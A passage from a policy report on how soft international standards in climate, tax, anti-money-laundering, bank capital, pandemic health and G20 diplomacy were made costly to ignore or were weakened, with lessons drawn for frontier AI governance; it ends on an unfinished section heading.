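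Emissions are also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Researchers can estimate them from fuel sales and industrial statistics without relying on a government's word, and UNEP gives the 2025 total to within about 9%. Even so, Shishlov and colleagues had to wait until the end of 2015 for the final data on a period that ended in 2012. AI risk has no comparable unit. Governments can count chips or measure computing power, but a company can make a model more dangerous without using more of either, and outsiders see its internal tests only if the company or the law allows it. Firm reporting rules are less useful if nobody has settled what the reports should measure.

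Falling prices for solar panels and batteries also helped climate negotiators. Governments could meet their pledges at lower cost, and some industries gained from stricter ones. Cheaper testing tools might help in the same way with some AI safety measures. But delaying a profitable model costs more as the model becomes more capable, so regular meetings alone are less likely to lead to stricter commitments on AI than they were on climate.

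## Finance: the global minimum tax, money-laundering rules and bank capital

A government that leaves the Paris Agreement faces no direct penalty. Three financial standards are not legally binding between countries, but other governments or banks have sometimes made them expensive to ignore. The standards are a minimum tax on large companies, rules against money laundering, and a minimum level of bank capital. The United States has played a different part in each, which matters a good deal for AI.

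### The minimum tax: how three EU hold-outs joined

In 2021 governments negotiated a global minimum tax to stop large companies from cutting their tax bills by moving profits to low-tax countries. The talks took place in the Inclusive Framework, a group convened by the OECD and the G20 that had 140 members by that October. The tax would apply to multinationals with yearly revenue above €750 million, according to the Government of Ireland. The agreement was only a political statement, so each government had to write the tax into its own law.

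In July 2021, 130 members accepted a rate of "at least 15%". Nine stayed out, according to EY: the EU members Ireland, Hungary and Estonia, plus Kenya, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Peru, Barbados and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. The EU members mattered most because EU tax laws need unanimity, so any one of them could have kept the tax out of the whole bloc. Ireland taxed company profits at 12.5% and Hungary at 9%.

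Ireland insisted on removing the words "at least", which left room for a higher rate later, according to The Vibes' *Ireland, Estonia agree to global tax reform; Hungary sole holdout* (2021). Baker McKenzie's *International* confirms that the October text set the rate at 15%. Ireland and Estonia accepted on 7 October. Hungary followed a day later, after winning what its government described as a ten-year transition for a special rate.

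That brought the total to 136 of the 140 members, according to KPMG's *OECD Inclusive Framework* (2021). Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka did not join. The negotiators had won over some of the nine members that stayed out in July, but they had lost Pakistan, which had supported the deal then.

Oxfam called the deal a "shameful and dangerous capitulation to the low-tax model" of countries like Ireland, The Vibes reported. The concession made the rate harder to raise later. But 15% was still more than Ireland or Hungary charged, so both had to accept a change.

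### Why staying out did not protect a low-tax country

Suppose a company makes a profit of 100 in a country that taxes it at 9%. The company pays 9, which is 6 less than the minimum. The low-tax country can collect the missing 6 through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect the 6 under the "income inclusion rule". If the home country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule", as Digital Policy Alert's *G7 countries adopted agreement on global minimum tax* explains.

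The actual bill is usually a little lower, because companies can exclude some profit linked to local buildings, equipment and wages. According to Bloomberg Tax, the exclusion shrinks over ten years to 5% of assets and 5% of payroll. A company with assets of 100 and a payroll of 100 in the low-tax country would then exclude 10 of its profit, and the top-up would fall from 6 to 5.4.

A government that refuses to join therefore can't keep the company's tax bill at 9. It can only choose whether to collect the other 6 itself or let another government collect it. This gives a hold-out a reason to join, instead of the veto it would have under consensus. Hungary's finance minister, Mihaly Varga, said that his country would collect the tax through "a targeted solution" and that the deal would not raise taxes on Hungarians, RFE/RL reported. Even after accepting the global text, Hungary used its EU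 veto to hold up the bloc's minimum tax law for about six months in 2022.

### The American exemption

The United States supported the deal in 2021 but never passed a law to match it, according to Fenwick. Other countries could therefore use the undertaxed profits rule to collect tax from American companies. In 2025 Congress considered responding with section 899 of a large tax bill, which would have raised taxes on companies and investors from countries whose taxes the United States considered unfair. Meijburg's *G7 Statement on global minimum taxes* (2025) notes that people called it the "revenge tax".

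On 28 June 2025, less than two weeks after the Kananaskis summit, the G7 governments accepted a "side-by-side" system that would exclude American groups from both the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule, on their foreign as well as their domestic profits (G7, 2025). In return, section 899 had to be removed, which the governments called "crucial" to the understanding they had reached.

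The G7 then took its deal to the wider group, much as Mexico took the Copenhagen Accord to the full climate conference. On 5 January 2026 the OECD announced that all 147 members of the Inclusive Framework had agreed to it. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the official justification is that American law already taxes companies' domestic and foreign profits firmly enough. Other countries can qualify for the same treatment, but RSM reported that only the United States qualified at the time of the announcement.

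American companies must still pay other countries' domestic top-up taxes, as EY (2026) pointed out. The table shows who can collect the missing 6 in the earlier example.

| Parent company | If the low-tax country has its own top-up | If it has none |
|---|---|---|
| German | The low-tax country | Germany |
| American, original rules | The low-tax country | Other countries where the group operates |
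| American, since January 2026 | The low-tax country | No other country under these rules; only US tax law applies |

Whether the exemption preserved the minimum tax or made it ineffective depends mostly on the last cell of the table. Low-tax countries introduced domestic top-up taxes partly because another government would otherwise collect the money. The exemption removed that threat for American companies. A country that abolished its top-up tax could now offer them a lower tax bill, but it would lose the tax on German and Japanese companies to Germany and Japan.

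The G7 governments promised to deal with any "substantial risks" to fair competition, and the January package provides for future reviews. Critics are less confident and, in RegFollower's summary, point to a loss of billions in revenue, special treatment for powerful multinationals, and a shift of momentum in tax reform from the OECD to the UN.

The exemption probably preserved more than it destroyed, at least so far. The 15% rate still applies to everyone else, and countries can still tax American subsidiaries on their own soil. A trade and tax fight with Washington might have led several governments to suspend the rules altogether, although nobody can know that. It also matters that the other members exempted one country instead of weakening the standard for all, whereas India gave every signatory the milder text in New Delhi.

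But the episode also showed other governments a way to bargain. The United States faced a penalty for staying out, threatened a larger one of its own, and won an exemption for its companies. A smaller country could not have done this. Kenya and Sri Lanka also stayed out in 2021, and no G7 statement exempted their companies.

### Money laundering: a politely worded list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989, after the United States had made money laundering a crime. According to the political scientist Julia Morse, in a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center, the US government worried that a law in one country would not stop money laundering and would put American banks at a disadvantage against foreign banks with no such law.

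The task force has 40 members, but its global network includes more than 200 jurisdictions and observers, according to FATF (2026), and most of them had no part in writing the standards. The recommendations are not legally binding, but officials from other countries inspect a government's laws and how well they work, and grade them against each standard. A country with enough failing grades becomes eligible for public listing. It gets some time to improve, and the task force lists it if it does too little.

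Most listed countries are on what outsiders call the "grey list", which names governments that have agreed to a plan to fix their weaknesses. The task force deliberately keeps the tone mild. When it began the current system in February 2010, it published the names under a heading about "improving" global compliance. Morse attributes the mild tone to members' reluctance to face the political consequences of openly punishing other countries. In FATF's *grey list* (2026), published in June, the task force still says it does not call for extra checks on these countries, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole classes of customers.

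Banks react to the grey list anyway. National regulators require them to identify their customers and check risky ones more closely, and can impose large fines if they don't. Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion over money laundering and breaches of sanctions. But regulators do not define exactly what makes a customer risky, and a bank can't easily judge the laws of a hundred countries for itself. The grey list gives it a simple signal with some authority. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit also tells American banks about each update, and in October 2026 it told them to take the lists into account, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported.

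The consequences for a listed country come from thousands of separate decisions by foreign banks, which check its payments more slowly, charge more for them, or close accounts that no longer seem worth the trouble. Local banks and their customers bear the cost and press their government to change the law. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad became important advocates of reform, although industries rarely lobby for stricter regulation of themselves.

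### What Morse found

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, called this process market enforcement and tested it by looking at laws that make financing terrorism a crime. Fewer than ten countries had such a law in 2001. Despite great political will after the attacks of 11 September that year, only about 20 countries had a strong law by 2009. By 2015, after the task force had started its new lists, more than 100 did.

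The comparison between listed and unlisted countries is more informative than the overall rise. In 2009 about 20% of the countries that were never listed already had a strong law, while none of the countries that would later be listed did. Sixty months into the new system, nearly all the listed countries had one, while the probability for an unlisted country was only about 25%. Morse estimates that listing made a country eight times as likely to adopt a strong law. Germany and Brazil, which the task force never listed, were slower than many listed countries.

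This evidence is less vulnerable to the selection problem than most research on compliance. Von Stein objected to the IMF study on the grounds that governments inclined to behave well had chosen to sign. Governments do not choose to get failing grades, and the listed countries started out behind. But other explanations are possible. Listed governments also got specific instructions and deadlines, which might have helped without any pressure from banks, and Turkey, a member of the task force, faced a threat of suspension as well as a listing. Morse's best answer is that the countries most dependent on cross-border banking changed their laws fastest, as one would expect if pressure from banks caused the changes.

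How much money listed countries lose is less certain. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, looked for sudden changes in money flows around the dates when the task force published its decisions. They estimated that grey-listing reduced inflows by between 1.3% and 2.6% of a country's quarterly GDP, with smaller and less reliable effects on outflows. They also reviewed earlier studies, several of which found little or no effect, and acknowledged that the results are sensitive to which countries are included and how listing is defined. A list could still change laws even if the harm is small, as long as finance ministers and bankers expect it to be large.

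The task force has a very good record of getting countries to change their laws, though it has no legal power. As of October 2024 it had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly named 112. It had removed 85 of those from its lists after they reformed, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency. Four more, including Bulgaria and Monaco, came off in October 2026.

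There is less evidence that the rules have reduced crime. Countries with comprehensive laws have had fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks, but Morse warned that their governments may also have been taking other precautions. Nobody has good data on how much money is laundered. The task force has tried to respond by grading whether laws work, not only whether they exist, and the round of inspections that began in late 2025 puts more weight on results.

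The pressure has also hurt people who had nothing to do with the offences. Vanuatu and Nauru had no foreign banking partner for a time, although new capital rules and other costs also contributed to banks' wider retreat from small countries. The task force cannot order banks to reopen accounts when it removes a country from its list, and Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back after removal.

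The pressure also doesn't work on every country. Iran has failed to carry out most of its plan since 2016 and remains on the more serious "black list" with North Korea, according to FIN-FSA's *FATF Plenary and Working Group Meetings 2026* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor. The task force asks its members to take active measures against both. Sanctions had already cut them off from much of the world's banking, so listing them could add little pressure. Other countries are too important for banks to avoid. Morse noted that weak American rules on trusts and real estate have helped people hide money in the United States. The task force's 40 members make every listing decision by consensus, as Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) explains, and it is hard to imagine them agreeing to list the United States, or banks avoiding it if they did.

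### Bank capital: the rule-makers loosen the rules

Large economies have started to move away from the Basel accords, a bank capital standard they wrote. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors do. It protects the public, but it costs the bank money, so each country has some reason to let its own banks hold less than their foreign competitors.

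The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and supervisors, published its first accord in 1988. It asked international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. The accord grew out of a joint capital standard that the United States and Britain announced in January 1987. Japan and other countries, whose banks might have had to meet that standard in New York and London, preferred to negotiate a common one. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the accord, most of them without a seat on the committee.

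After the 2008 financial crisis the committee wrote a stricter version, Basel III, and its members began grading one another's rules. The grades have had less effect than the task force's. In 2014 the reviewers found the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. European banks kept borrowing and lending around the world much as before, and no regulator told other banks to treat European customers as riskier because of the grade.

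The last part of Basel III is running into trouble in the United States. In 2023 American regulators proposed a version that could have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20%. They withdrew it in March 2026 and issued three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026) reported that the new plan would lower requirements by about 5%.

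Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that finishing the rules would let banks plan with more certainty, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Gayed (2026) wrote in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* that the Fed's board is due to vote on 10 December. If the board approves the rules, the United States will be able to say that it has completed Basel III, but its banks will hold less capital than they do now. A count of the countries that have adopted the accord would still record that as a success.

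In January 2025 Britain postponed its own version of the bank capital rules by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American plans. The EU put most of its version into effect in 2025 but delayed the rules on trading risks, also to 2027, to avoid putting its banks at a disadvantage. The importance of London and New York as financial centres helped bring other countries up to a common standard in 1987, but it now makes other countries reluctant to be stricter than the United States.

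Capital rules also lack the minimum tax's financial incentive for countries to correct each other's lapses. Under the minimum tax, if one country undertaxes a company, another can collect the difference as revenue. Nobody else earns anything by correcting a country that lets its banks run with too little capital, and the harm may not appear until the next crisis.

### Who could make soft AI rules costly to ignore?

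No company or country loses much business today by ignoring an AI summit declaration. The Future of Life Institute's index of AI companies is a little like the task force's grades, but no bank, insurer or customer has to act on a company's poor mark. Regulators gave the grey list its force by fining banks that took on risky customers carelessly, and no similar penalties back the index.

One proposal would copy the financial model quite closely. In 2023 Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues suggested an international AI organization that would certify countries, not individual companies, for how well they oversee AI. They modeled it on the task force and on the bodies that set rules for aviation and shipping. Governments would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialized chips. A country that refused the standards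 would lose customers and supplies even if it had never signed an agreement.

This would put strong pressure on a middle-sized country that hoped to attract AI companies with lax rules, but it would require clear grades. The task force can check whether a country has made financing terrorism a crime, but inspectors would find it much harder to agree on whether a government adequately supervises a model whose dangerous abilities its own developer does not fully understand. They could start with narrower questions, such as whether the law requires incident reports or gives outside testers access.

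The United States is the more serious difficulty, because its companies design the most advanced chips. An import ban aimed at American AI products would resemble the undertaxed profits rule, which Washington has already opposed. European businesses also depend on American models, as the shutdown of two Anthropic systems in June 2026 showed. Without American support, a certification scheme might end up exempting American companies, the most important ones in AI.

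The EU has the same kind of leverage on a more modest scale, because developers that want European customers have to follow European law. Through its code of practice, the EU already asks for safety frameworks from companies that ignored the promises they made in Seoul. This gives companies some commercial reason to follow a non-binding text without a new international body, but only as long as the EU is willing to risk a dispute.

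The US-led alliance that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed at Evian would include the most important potential hold-out, the United States, from the start, as the task force did. Washington pushed for money-laundering rules abroad after it had adopted strict ones at home, and when its own banks stood to lose from the difference. It might want an AI alliance under similar conditions. American AI companies face few federal safety duties, so they have little to gain from imposing the same duties on foreign rivals. If Congress passed a demanding law, they would have a reason to ask for an international one.

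## Health: the WHO Pandemic Agreement and the vote on chronic disease

All three financial standards began with American backing. In health, other governments have had to continue while the United States was leaving. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect a year later, according to Rubio and Kennedy's *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio* (2026). The remaining members adopted a pandemic treaty but postponed its hardest part. They also brought new health regulations into force under a rule that binds every state that doesn't object in time. At the UN in New York, a large majority outvoted the United States on a declaration about chronic disease.

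### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

Governments began work on a pandemic treaty in 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading. Under its central bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and drug makers that joined the system would give WHO access to some of the vaccines, treatments and tests they made. The target is 20% of those companies' output during a pandemic, including at least 10% as a donation, according to Third World Network's *WHO* (2025). African governments had wanted more, and South Africa said on their behalf that the region had shared its pathogens "often without equitable returns".

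The promise covers only the companies that take part. If companies making half the world's supply of a vaccine joined, 20% of their output would be 10% of world supply, and the guaranteed donation would be 5% of world supply.

By May 2025 negotiators had agreed on 35 articles but not on how the exchange would work. They moved the details to an annex and gave themselves another year to write it.

Most members hoped to adopt the Pandemic Agreement by consensus, but Slovakia called for a vote. Its prime minister was sceptical of COVID-19 vaccines, according to Reuters' *World Health Organization members vote in favour of global pandemic agreement* (2025). On 19 May a committee of the World Health Assembly, WHO's annual meeting, approved the text by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained and 46 were absent. Abstentions didn't count as votes cast, so the required two-thirds majority was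 83. The full Assembly adopted the Agreement by consensus the next day.

The eleven countries that abstained had little in common. Iran thought the text did too little for developing countries, Italy wanted to protect national sovereignty, and Poland had not finished its domestic review. Five of the eleven were EU members, although the EU had pressed developing countries to compromise so the talks could finish quickly. Egypt complained that a vote went against three years of work towards consensus. But because the Assembly could vote, Slovakia's objection did not delay the other countries or force them to change the text.

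Slovakia also argued, with some justification, that the Agreement was "legally incomplete" without its annex. Governments can sign the Agreement only after they have adopted the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. As a result, no government has signed or ratified the Agreement more than eighteen months after its adoption.

### Why the annex is late

A working group started on the annex in July 2025 and missed its deadline the following May, so the Assembly gave it another year. The group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. Members again committed to finishing it, this time by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

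Much of the dispute is about timing. A company that has a pathogen's genetic sequence may not need the physical sample, and a country that has already shared both has little left to bargain with. Developing countries therefore want companies to sign binding contracts when they get access, as Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79*. Cullinan (2026) describes a stricter proposal from African governments in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. Samples and data would stay with the countries or regions that collected them, and a manufacturer would have to accept their conditions for using the data and sign a contract with WHO before receiving either.

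Some richer countries worry that strict terms would keep companies away. At the 2025 Assembly, Switzerland called for voluntary approaches to sharing benefits, and Japan warned that without industry's support the Agreement would be "a castle in the air".

In September 2026 governments still had to settle some very basic questions, including how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether to leave out influenza viruses. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, found the mood calm, and a few delegations saw no reason to rush. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, was more worried and warned that ideological polarization over access to pathogens could derail the Agreement, according to Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026).

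Postponing a hard issue usually weakens the governments that care most about it, because the others already have what they wanted. The negotiators guarded against this by making signature depend on the annex, so richer countries can't secure the parts on preventing and detecting outbreaks while leaving vaccine-sharing for later. But this means the 35 finished articles don't yet bind anyone. Think Global Health doubted early on that countries would have much leverage in the meantime.

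The Copenhagen Accord also left its hardest part blank, and the largest emitters filled in their targets within weeks. But each government could write its own climate pledge, whereas governments must agree on a single text for the annex. The working group had a deadline, a clear mandate and a call from world leaders at the UN to finish, and it still has no agreement. This is a discouraging precedent for the UN's AI Dialogue, whose co-chairs must seek common understandings by May 2027 with far less preparation.

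The governments still negotiating disagree among themselves, as at the Antalya climate conference. American resistance can't explain the deadlock, because Trump's order also took the United States out of these negotiations.

It is too early to call the postponement a failure, since an annex adopted in May would be only a year late. But the Assembly will also elect WHO's next head that month, and Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, expects the election to affect the talks.

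### The Health Regulations: bound unless they object

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states to rules on how they report and respond to outbreaks. On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly agreed on amendments that, among other things, created a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency".

Most treaties bind a government only after it takes action, usually by signing and ratifying. Amendments to the Regulations bind a government unless it rejects them by a deadline. WHO's director-general notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, and each then had ten months to reject them or enter reservations, according to a minister's answer published by the UK Parliament. The amendments took effect a year after the notification for every government that had not rejected them.

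Under the UN General Assembly's silence procedure, a single objection stops a draft for everyone, whereas a state that objects to the health amendments exempts only itself and cannot veto them for others.

Eleven states rejected the amendments, according to New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper. The other 185 (94%) came under the new rules within sixteen months of the Assembly's decision. By comparison, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which requires each government to ratify, had one ratification after two years.

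The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. Without this rejection, the amendments would have bound it even after it left WHO, according to *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025) from HHS, the US health department. HHS also wrongly said the new rules would let WHO order global lockdowns. The South Centre (2025), an organization of developing countries, points out that the amendments give WHO no new powers, and WHO still cannot compel governments to act.

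Italy's letter of rejection has the same date as the American one, according to the Italian news agency 9colonne. C-Fam's *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel* reports that Israel also opted out. Italy and Israel had both abstained on the Pandemic Agreement two months earlier.

The states that opted out are still bound by the earlier version of the Regulations, and they can withdraw their rejections at any time. A future American government could therefore accept the amendments without reopening negotiations.

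This method works only because governments agreed, in WHO's founding treaty, to let the Assembly use it. No AI body has this power, and each government would have to agree explicitly to grant it. By von Stein's reasoning, silence is also weak evidence that a government means to comply, because staying silent takes no effort. Critics had already complained of low compliance with the earlier Regulations, and the South Centre considers implementation the real challenge for the new ones.

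An opt-out rule could still be a good way to update an AI agreement once one existed. Governments could accept a duty to report on dangerous capabilities and let a technical committee revise the list of those capabilities, with each revision binding every government that did not object. Because AI changes so fast, the deadlines for objecting would have to be much shorter than WHO's.

### What negotiators gave up on chronic disease

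Chronic diseases such as cancer, diabetes and heart disease kill more than 43 million people a year. The UN planned to approve a non-binding declaration on these diseases and on mental health at a leaders' meeting on 25 September 2025. Under the General Assembly's rules for the meeting, governments had to agree on the text in advance by consensus.

They weakened it a good deal before it passed. The table compares the UN General Assembly's *Zero draft Political declaration of the fourth high-level meeting*, from May 2025, with the *Political declaration of the fourth high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which it passed in December.

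| Subject | Draft of May 2025 | Text adopted in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | "Increase taxation" on tobacco, alcohol and sugary drinks | "Consider" new or higher taxes on tobacco and alcohol |
| Tax target for 2030 | 80% of countries tax all three products at the levels WHO recommends | 80% of countries have policies and legal and fiscal measures on chronic disease |
| Tobacco advertising | Eliminate it | Restrict it, "as appropriate" |
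| Cigarette packs | Graphic warnings and plain packaging | Health warnings |
| Alcohol | Ban or restrict advertising, limit sales, enforce drink-driving laws | Consider "marketing and availability measures" |
| Mental health budgets | Raise the average from 2% of public health spending to at least 5% by 2030 | Raise spending, with no figure |
| Protection from medical costs by 2030 | Policies in 80% of countries | Policies in 60% of countries |

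The declaration kept its three main targets for 2030: 150 million fewer tobacco users, 150 million more people with their high blood pressure under control, and 150 million more with access to mental health care. Earlier declarations had no targets of this kind, according to Health Policy Watch's *Weakened UN Political Declaration on NCDs Removes Target to Tax Harmful Products*. Negotiators also made a few additions, such as naming air pollution as a main risk factor.

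It isn't clear how many of the concessions were meant for the United States. Sources told Health Policy Watch that Washington had insisted on removing most references to WHO's recommendations. Alison Cox of the NCD Alliance, a coalition of health groups, blamed lobbying by the tobacco, alcohol and food industries. She also noted that many EU countries opposed higher alcohol taxes because of their wine producers. The Examination's *Draft UN declaration rolls back proposed restrictions on sugary drinks, tobacco* (2025) reports that other campaigners also blamed industry but gave no evidence. Some of the weaker wording probably won the support of governments that later voted for the text.

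### From a broken silence to a vote

Luxembourg and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which led the negotiations, learned on 2 September that one delegation would not join. They forwarded the text anyway and called it "the broadest possible consensus", as Fletcher (2025) reports in *UN Declaration on Noncommunicable Diseases Fails to Win Approval*. Patricia Espinosa had used the same idea when she overruled Bolivia in Cancún.

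The United States had objected to the draft under the silence procedure. On 18 September it asked other governments to keep the text off the meeting's agenda, because the General Assembly had required consensus and there was none (US Mission to the UN's *Diplomatic Note ECOSOC 2025-112* (2025)). The American procedural argument was strong, since the rule called for agreement "in advance by consensus" and one government had refused.

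The US objections to the content were weaker. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the meeting that the declaration went too far on taxes, promoted "destructive gender ideology" and implied a right to abortion. But the text only asks governments to consider taxes, and it does not mention abortion. One paragraph does call for "a gender perspective" on disease, wording that negotiators added after May. Deleting it might have removed one complaint, but the United States was also objecting to things the text did not contain, so it was unlikely to accept a slightly softer version.

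Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, referred the declaration to the full Assembly. Health Policy Watch's *Near Unanimous Adoption of UN Declaration on NCDs and Mental Health* (2025) reports that it passed on 15 December by 175 votes to 2, with Argentina joining the United States in opposition and Paraguay abstaining. The resolution describes the declaration as "considered" by the September meeting, which leaves open whether the meeting had approved it.

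The majority no longer needed American consent once the text went to a vote, but it did not use the vote to strengthen the text. The paragraph on taxes passed in December with the same wording it had in September, although Norway had said publicly that it regretted losing the tax targets. Reopening the text might have lost the support of the governments that had wanted those targets removed, but the majority could have lost dozens of votes and still won. Negotiators who expect a vote could make their concessions to a hold-out conditional on its support, and restore the stronger wording if it refuses.

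### What the majority kept and what it lost

Supporters of going ahead can point out that the delay lasted less than three months. The declaration has numerical targets, the UN secretary-general must report on progress by the end of 2030, and leaders are due to meet again in 2031. Safura Abdool Karim, a public health lawyer, told The Examination that such a text gives governments "ammunition" when industries attack their health laws, which also explains why she objected so strongly to the weaker wording.

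Jeremy Farrar, a senior WHO official, thought the declaration mattered less than what governments did at home. The results of earlier declarations support his view. Governments approved texts in 2011, 2014 and 2018 without a vote, but only 19 of the UN's 193 members are on track to cut early deaths from chronic disease by a third by 2030. If consensus on those texts did so little, losing it in 2025 may not matter much. It is too early to tell whether the 2025 text will do better.

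The losses from the American departure are more serious. The United States was WHO's largest funder. In May 2025 the other members agreed to raise membership fees by 20% but still approved a reduced budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). WHO also risks losing outbreak data and expertise from American agencies, although the earlier Health Regulations still require the United States to report dangerous outbreaks.

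But the decision to go ahead didn't cause these losses. Trump ordered the withdrawal four months before the Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement and eleven months before the vote on chronic disease. Waiting for American agreement would probably have left the other governments with the same smaller budget and neither text. The same is true of the climate agreements that the United States has left.

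The absence of the United States matters more for some problems than for others. A tobacco tax in Kenya improves health there whether or not the United States supports the declaration. Frontier AI is more like a pandemic than like tobacco, because the danger can cross borders and a few countries produce much of what others would need to deal with it. A majority vote at the UN can't give the other members access to American vaccines or American AI models.

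Contracts with companies might fill part of this gap. The annex could let an American drug maker promise vaccines to WHO even though the American government has left the organization, much as American AI companies made their own commitments in Seoul. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these contracts would be legally binding. But the American government could still restrict vaccine exports in an emergency.

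## The G20: recorded dissent, chairs' summaries and the proposed Manchester Compact

Governments could outvote the United States on chronic disease because the UN General Assembly has voting rules. The G20 has no voting rules, founding treaty or permanent staff. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union, and each host runs it for a year. When a member refuses a text, the host has to drop the subject, soften the wording or record the disagreement, and hosts have done all three.

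### Hamburg: one paragraph for Washington, another for everyone else

President Trump announced his first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement five weeks before the G20 met in Hamburg in July 2017. Germany, the host, recorded the disagreement in two paragraphs of the leaders' declaration. In one, the leaders took note of the American decision, and the United States set out its own policy, including an offer to help other countries use fossil fuels "more cleanly and efficiently". In the other, the remaining leaders called the Paris Agreement "irreversible" and approved their own climate and energy plan. The United States still accepted the rest of the declaration.

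Argentina and Japan copied this arrangement at the next two summits, which let them start from the previous year's paragraphs instead of negotiating a weaker sentence that Washington might accept. After the United States rejoined the Paris Agreement, all the leaders endorsed it in Rome in 2021. They also promised to end public finance that year for new coal plants abroad that don't capture their emissions. China had announced a similar decision a month earlier, so the promise required less change than it seemed.

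Supporting the majority's paragraph committed a government to little. Turkey was among the supporters in Hamburg, but President Erdoğan said as the summit ended that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement made Turkish ratification less likely. Turkey did not ratify it until October 2021.

Recorded dissent suited climate change because the other members could cut most of the G20's emissions without American permission. On frontier AI, a count of supporters could mislead. If only the United States dissented, 20 of the 21 members would support the text, but they would have at most a quarter of the computing power in the UN panel's estimate. If China dissented too, a host could still accurately write that "most members" supported the text, though they would have at most a tenth of that computing power.

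### Ukraine: the same paragraphs accepted and then refused

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was harder to accommodate in a joint text because the members disagreed about a fellow member's conduct. In April several Western finance ministers walked out of a meeting in Washington when their Russian colleague spoke, and the group published no communiqué. Indonesia, that year's host, issued chair's summaries after the finance ministers' meetings in July and October.

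The leaders managed to agree on a full declaration in Bali that November. They wrote that "most members strongly condemned the war in Ukraine" and that there were "other views and different assessments". Russia could accept this because the passage reported a disagreement without settling it and, unlike the Hamburg text, did not name the dissenters.

The agreement lasted about three months. When India proposed the same paragraphs to finance ministers in February 2023, Russia and China refused them. India published a chair's summary with a footnote naming both countries, and it had to do much the same after the foreign ministers' meeting a week later.

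At the New Delhi summit in September 2023, India secured agreement by softening the text on Ukraine. The leaders wrote that all states must refrain from using force to take territory, but did not condemn Russia. Ukraine's foreign ministry said the G20 had "nothing to be proud of". Finance ministers agreed on a communiqué the next month, but failed again in February 2024 under Brazil's presidency, partly over Gaza. Brazil then moved geopolitics into a separate statement that it issued alone, and by July the ministers agreed on economic matters.

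Much practical work continued throughout. During Indonesia's presidency, G20 members helped set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank, which awarded its first $338 million in grants in July 2023. Zambia's government creditors, co-chaired by China and France, agreed in June 2023 to restructure $6.3 billion of debt under a G20 framework, four months after China refused the Ukraine paragraphs. In New Delhi, the leaders encouraged efforts to triple the world's renewable energy capacity, a goal that nearly all governments took up at the UN climate conference three months later.

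The chair's summaries probably deserve only modest credit for this. The Pandemic Fund had the World Bank's staff and donors' money, and Zambia's creditors wanted to recover their loans. The summaries helped by letting finance officials keep meeting while their governments argued about a war. They would help similarly in AI talks if officials already had a joint project with a budget, such as testing models, but would help less if the disputed text were the whole project.

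### Johannesburg: a declaration without the next host

The United States boycotted the 2025 summit in Johannesburg. It told South Africa beforehand that it would oppose any declaration presented as the consensus of the G20 and would accept only a chair's statement. The leaders who came still adopted a declaration at the start of the meeting on 22 November. The declaration included language on climate change and poor countries' debt. Argentina said it could not endorse the text.

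South Africa treated this as consensus, much as Mexico had in Cancún when it overruled Bolivia. But this time the objector, the United States, became the group's host within weeks, and it did not invite South Africa to its meetings. At the end of June 2026, the leaders' negotiators met in Washington to work on this year's declaration. Two delegates said the Americans had pressed to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). The Americans wanted to concentrate on immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade".

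The Trump administration would probably have narrowed the agenda whatever South Africa had published. The declaration recorded what the other members supported, and governments can still cite it, but little of it seems to have carried over into the G20's own work. The G20 has no secretariat and depends on each host to continue what the last one started, so a text that the next host rejects is unlikely to last there.

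### Chapel Hill: consensus on American terms

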